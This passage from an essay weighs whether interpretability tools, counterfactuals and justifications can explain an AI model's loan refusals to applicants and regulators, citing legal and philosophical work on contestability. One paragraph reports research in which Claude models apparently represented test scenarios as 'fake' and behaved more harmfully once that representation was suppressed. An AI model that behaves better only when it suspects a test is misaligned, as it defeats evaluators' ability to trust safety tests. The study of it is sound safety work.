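Anthropic's researchers accept most of these criticisms and treat their graphs as a source of hypotheses. In the rigged code tool example, readable descriptions suggested an explanation, and an attribution graph then supported it. Methods that depend on the same activations are not entirely independent, but they can fail in different ways. Researchers outside Anthropic have also repeated some of the work, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, hosts replications and extensions of the graphs by researchers from five organisations. The open library *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) lets others make graphs for models they run themselves, and its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

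In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make models themselves easier to read by training small ones in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They could then isolate simple circuits, such as one that picks the right closing quotation mark in a line of code. But these models were less capable than ordinary ones that used similar computing power, and the approach was hard to scale up. A lender could not use it to explain why an existing frontier model refused a loan, and would have to switch to a weaker model built to be readable.

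*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which identifies words that a model's activations make it more likely to write. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at one position would affect the model's output at that position and all later ones, then average the result over 1,000 prompts. Applied to a new text, the lens gives a ranked list of words, many of which appear in neither the input nor the output. In safety tests of Claude models, the list sometimes included "fake" or "fictional", and suppressing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

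If the word "Muslim" ranked highly while a model assessed a loan file that never mentioned religion, that would be a good reason to test names and other stand-ins for religion. The ranking would not show that religion affected the decision, because a model can represent something without using it. The lens can also miss a factor, since its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

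### Why a graph is not yet a reason

Even a correct graph would leave out what the refused applicant most needs to know. Suppose the model contains a "refuse" feature. It receives an input of 1 from the low income and 1 from the missed payment, and becomes active when the total passes a threshold:

| | Input from income | Input from missed payment | Threshold | Changes needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
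| Version A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | both |
| Version B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | either one |

The two versions have identical links, so drawings of their graphs would look the same. An analyst who also knew the threshold could work out which changes would lead to approval. But a real model has many such features, and the analyst would still have to confirm the prediction by changing the file and rerunning the model, which gives the answer even without the graph.

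The strength of a path in the graph can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to favour certain habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the path through the features for these trained habits was weak, and several other paths promoted the same answer more strongly. Yet when the researchers pushed those features to negative values, the answer changed to "vegetables". Someone who read only the graph might have dismissed the decisive path. The researchers found parallel paths like these in almost every prompt they examined.

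Each graph also explains only one token. If the model reasons in writing before it decides, the graph for "refused" may lead mainly to the last sentence of the reasoning, which already recommends refusal. To trace the decision back to the file, the analyst would need more graphs for earlier tokens, and the chain of thought may contain thousands of tokens.

A finished circuit analysis would also fail to meet the EU standard of intelligibility. A graph with hundreds of nodes is no easier for an applicant to understand than the complex formula that the Court of Justice considered insufficient. A short summary would be readable, but the applicant could not check people's choices about what to leave out.

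| Condition | Result for circuits and other readings of internals |
|---|---|
| Contrast | not met by a graph of one output; possible if researchers compare refusal with approval |
| Causal truth | possible for components that pass interventions in the original model; not established by a description or a list of words |
| Coverage | not met, because links do not show which changes to the file would lead to approval |
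| No material omission | not met, because much of the computation is missing, though these tools can reveal factors nobody had listed |
| Intelligibility | poor for graphs; good for descriptions, which may be false |
| Checkability | possible for open models; otherwise only with the provider's cooperation |

A lender should therefore not have to give applicants a circuit, and giving them one should not satisfy its duty. Readings of a model's internals are more useful to an authority with a specific question that rerunning the model cannot answer, such as why a postcode affected a decision. The provider would have to do the analysis, and the authority should ask it to report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

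## Whether explaining the model is the right demand

Lenders and researchers can use all five methods to find out why a model refused a loan. But an applicant may care more about whether the refusal was right, and even a true explanation can fail to settle that. Some critics therefore want the law to require different information, a legal justification, or a simpler model instead. Others object that a duty to explain would demand more of models than anyone demands of loan officers.

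### What would show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two ways a decision can be wrong by the decision-maker's own aims. Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. Let y be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not. The normatively correct decision is to approve if y = 1. Nobody can know y in advance, so the lender aims to approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ. If p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with facts x, the epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ. The lender doesn't know p either, so it approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file, which may contain mistakes.

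A refusal is normatively contestable if approval was the normatively correct decision, and epistemically contestable if approval was the epistemically correct one. Take four applicants whom a model refuses because it puts their chance of repaying at 70%, below a threshold of 80%:

| Applicant | True chance, given the facts | Would repay | Refusal is contestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | normatively and epistemically |
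| 2 | 70% | yes | normatively only |
| 3 | 90% | no | epistemically only |
| 4 | 70% | no | on neither ground |

Applicants usually can't tell from an explanation of the model which row they are in. Freiesleben and colleagues combine three kinds of explanation with common-sense rules about lending, and show that a conflict between the two reveals at most an error in the applicant's case or a similar one. For example, an applicant might learn that the model refused the loan at an income of 2,100 euros but would have approved it at 2,110. If ten euros should make no difference, one of those decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval.

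LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one file, can prove even less. If the sum fits well enough and gives income a negative weight, although more income should help, the model's estimate must be wrong for some nearby file. Every nearby decision could still be correct. Anchors looks for facts that almost always keep the decision the same in similar files. It might show that an applicant's debts almost guarantee refusal when the applicant thinks a high salary should guarantee approval. If enough similar files combine those debts with such a salary, some of the refusals are wrong, though perhaps not this one. Both conclusions assume that the common-sense rule is correct, and it may not be. For example, a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

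These results concern only accuracy, because Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside. If changing only the applicant's religion turns a refusal into an approval, the applicant has grounds for complaint without proving that they would have repaid. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that such a comparison can be enough by itself to contest a decision when the factor is clearly prohibited. They also set a lower bar for contestability, requiring only information that shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning the decision. Still, both papers conclude that counterfactual explanations alone are not enough.

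### Three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues would have decision-makers disclose conflicting predictions, let people correct wrong data, and consider facts that the model never saw.

Conflicting predictions matter because developers could usually have built many models that fit the data equally well. Suppose 100 such models split 70 to 30 in favour of refusing an applicant. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong. In general, if the data on file are correct,

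chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

where the chance is that of a model drawn at random from the equally good ones. A lender can't train 100 frontier models, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one model. If a model refuses a file in 70 of 100 runs, at least 30 runs gave the wrong decision. Agreement proves much less, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

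Wrong data are easier to deal with. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing her the record would reveal it directly, and the bank could then correct the figure and run the model again. For a language model, the record should include the application, the documents the software retrieved and the results of any searches.

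The third kind, overruling evidence, is a fact outside the model's data that would change the decision. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. In practice, a scoring model has no input for an unexpected fact, so the person has to persuade a human that it matters. Unlike these older systems, a language model could read a new letter and reassess the file, but it might not give the letter the right weight.

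Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already give people rights to all three kinds. The case is good for correcting data and for submitting new facts, since the GDPR lets people see their data and express their point of view. It is weaker for conflicting predictions, where it rests largely on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and a recital about minimising errors.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

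Both papers would also let applicants test the model themselves. Someone planning a new application can usefully ask about facts they can change, such as income, while someone contesting a refusal needs to ask about facts that should not count and that they mostly can't change, such as ethnicity. Huang and Grote therefore doubt that a single counterfactual could serve both purposes. They would also let a person rely on any counterfactual that reveals an improper factor, even if a smaller change to something else would also have reversed the decision.

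Forbidden factors can also combine. A model might reject a woman who is not white, still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, and approve a white man with the same file. To test for this, a lender could start by changing all the forbidden factors at once, although opposite effects might cancel out.

Huang and Grote propose limiting how many questions each person can ask, because enough answers could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private data. Arunkumar warns that giving every reason for denying someone access to a computer system can help an attacker, but recommends that explanations of decisions about benefits name every reason or at least say that more than one applies.

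A bigger problem is that people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to patients who know all their own habits but not which one causes their headaches, and suggest that case workers help them. Experience with the existing right to request personal data supports this worry. According to *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), mainly journalists and insiders have used it effectively. Applicants' questions should therefore supplement an authority's checks, not replace them.

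All six conditions still apply despite this challenge, because applicants must know that the model used a factor before they can object to it. The challenge does add duties for the lender, which should show applicants the data, tell them how often the model refused the same file, and reconsider the decision when they supply new facts. The checkability condition should also cover the applicant, who could ask a few questions with expert help.

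### Justification instead of explanation

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that companies comply on paper while consumers learn nothing they can use. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. People expect a judge to connect the relevant facts and laws in an argument, not to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the case. A court that relies on an expert must also do more than say that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should do more than cite the score.

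Górski's objection holds for formulas and attribution scores, which most applicants could not use. It is weaker against a sentence such as "We would have approved this loan without the missed payment", which applicants can understand without technical knowledge. He also accepts that explanations can reveal, for example, that a model discriminates by age.

If a justification need not match what caused the decision, an applicant loses most of what the six conditions protect. A lender whose model penalised an applicant's religion could write a flawless letter citing low income. The applicant could raise their income, reapply and be refused again. Such letters would also be very easy to produce, since in Veldanda's experiment language models could justify either of two opposite decisions on the same case almost every time. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with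 logical rules as a safeguard, and describes the likely results as "seemingly convincing". Such justifications would be plausible without being faithful, and would fall short of EU and US law, which both require an explanation to be true.

Judges' reasons are useful because a higher court can examine whether they support the ruling, and because people in similar cases can demand the same treatment. The comparison with judges leaves this out. A law could similarly require a lender that justified a refusal by one missed payment to treat everyone with that record the same way. But an authority could enforce this only by checking how the model treats other files, the kind of test that a pure justification was supposed to make unnecessary.

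In his abstract, Górski asks for a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, and this version of his proposal is much stronger. It would add a seventh condition, that the lender must say why each cited factor is a legitimate reason to refuse credit. Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board has endorsed provide some support for this, since they call for companies to explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent, but US credit law does not require such a justification.

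### Vredenburgh's defence of a right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the best argument for such a condition. It describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family, and could know exactly which factor led to their rejection without seeing why it was objectionable. If the employer had to state why the test was relevant to the job, they could dispute that reason.

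Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This matters most in institutions people cannot realistically avoid. She argues that explanations are necessary to protect this interest, and that the burden of providing them is tolerable if they describe rules at a high level and experts help people use them free of charge.

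Vredenburgh's right would require less than the six conditions in one important respect. The causal explanations it includes concern what generally leads to an outcome, such as repaying a loan, and she distinguishes them from counterfactuals about a model's inputs and outputs. She thinks people can often hold decision-makers to account without knowing the reasons behind their own case. In Australia, an algorithm used to detect welfare fraud spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. This produced false debts for people with seasonal work, who could correct them once they knew the general method.

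That worked because the system had a simple rule. A frontier model has no such rule to publish, and a list of its main factors would not tell an applicant whether changing one of them is enough to change the decision. Vredenburgh anticipates part of this problem. When the stakes are high and a decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to meet the criteria. She says US law treats credit as an entitlement, so by her test a refused applicant seems to need the information that the condition of coverage requires.

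Critics doubt that there is a right to explanation. The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects that people often want to know why a factor mattered, but an automated system has no reasons to give. She also doubts that anyone can reliably identify which factors made a difference to an opaque system's decision. She would instead judge a system by its outcomes, for example by checking whether it consistently favours the rich.

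Rerunning the model answers much of Taylor's doubt about finding the factors, as long as the same version is still available. The lender can also be asked for its own reasons for using a factor, since it chose the model and wrote the instruction. Checking outcomes is still essential for finding biases that show up only across many files. But a refused applicant learns nothing from it about their own file, and Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

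Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a right to an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a general right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because many would go unnoticed without explanations.

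Another objection is that explanations can make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that useful explanations must be true and open to independent checks, and that both requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers must discover their criteria as they go. Their argument may well apply to choosing a research director, but it applies less to consumer loans, where a lender can set most of its criteria in advance. They also accept that legality, fairness and trust can justify detailed explanations in particular cases, and laws against discrimination make lending a strong candidate.

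### Using only models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She argues that attempts to explain opaque models are likely to perpetuate bad practices. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that opaque models are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. If a lender scored applicants with a short points table, it could calculate exactly which changes would have led to approval, and an authority could check the answer by hand.

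The usual reply is that simple models make more mistakes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses several philosophers who give priority to accuracy, including Alex London, who argues that choosing a less accurate medical system because it is easier to explain can leave diseases undiagnosed. But Buijsman also cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A lender whose loan applications consist of a dozen numbers should therefore have to show that an opaque model is better before using one.

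An accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions either, because people may use it badly. In one experiment Buijsman describes, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. This was largely because they kept their original answer 72% of the time when the system disagreed with them. In another, professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. A lender can't assume that an officer's approval makes up for a missing explanation.

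Rudin's proposal is harder to apply when the file consists of text, because a points table can't take a letter as input. A lender could use a language model to extract facts such as income and the number of missed payments, then apply a readable rule to make the decision. The applicant could check the extracted facts against their own documents, and the lender could explain exactly how the rule used them. This fails if the model also gives a score such as "credibility of the applicant's letter, 1 to 5", because the lender would then have to explain that score. Extracting only a strict list of facts avoids this problem but discards anything in the letter that nobody anticipated.

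Buijsman would allow opaque systems as long as they do not determine the decision that people need explained. At one health insurer, software automatically pays claims with high scores, and employees assess the rest without its help. Every rejection therefore comes from a person who can explain it. A lender could copy this arrangement but would still have reason to test the model. If the model sent applicants from one religion to manual review more often than others, more of them would face a possible refusal, and no loan officer's explanation would reveal this.

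Rudin's challenge adds a requirement that comes before the six conditions and leaves their content unchanged. A lender should have to justify using a model whose decisions are hard to explain when a readable one would do about as well. A lender that can't meet the conditions with a frontier model can still use a simpler one.

### Loan officers misreport their reasons too

In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by choosing a plausible cause, much as an observer would. Loan officers presumably do this too, so it seems like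 a double standard for a rule to reject a model's account of itself but accept a loan officer's.

Several critics make some version of the objection that a right to explanation would hold automated decisions to a higher standard than human ones. Taylor notes that it would demand far more scrutiny than anyone applied to bank managers. Karlan and Kugelberg think it is unwarranted to single out automated decisions for extra justification. Taylor also reports the opposite view, held by Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

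The best reason for treating models differently is that lenders can test them. Unlike a loan officer, a model can reassess a file it has refused as if for the first time, even 100 times with one fact changed. Lenders can do this at little cost as long as they keep the right records and that version of the model stays available. The legal standard can still be the same for both, as it already is in US credit law: the stated reasons must be true, but the proof that a lender can reasonably provide differs.

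A biased model can also affect many more applicants than a prejudiced loan officer, because its bias affects every application it assesses. If several lenders use the same model, an error that leads one of them to refuse an applicant may leave that applicant unable to borrow anywhere else.

Neither argument supports an unlimited burden. If testing a model cost so much that lenders went back to loan officers, applicants might get decisions that were just as biased and harder to examine. Authorities should not exempt officers just because their reasons are harder to verify. Human decisions can be tested to some extent by sending lenders applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If a provider has withdrawn the model version a lender used, the lender can no longer claim that its model is easier to test than a person.

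The comparison with people therefore supports the limits already in the six conditions, which do not require an explanation to describe the model's mechanism or list trivial influences. It gives no reason to drop the requirement that the explanation be causally true, because lenders could then ignore evidence about a model that they could never have obtained about an officer.
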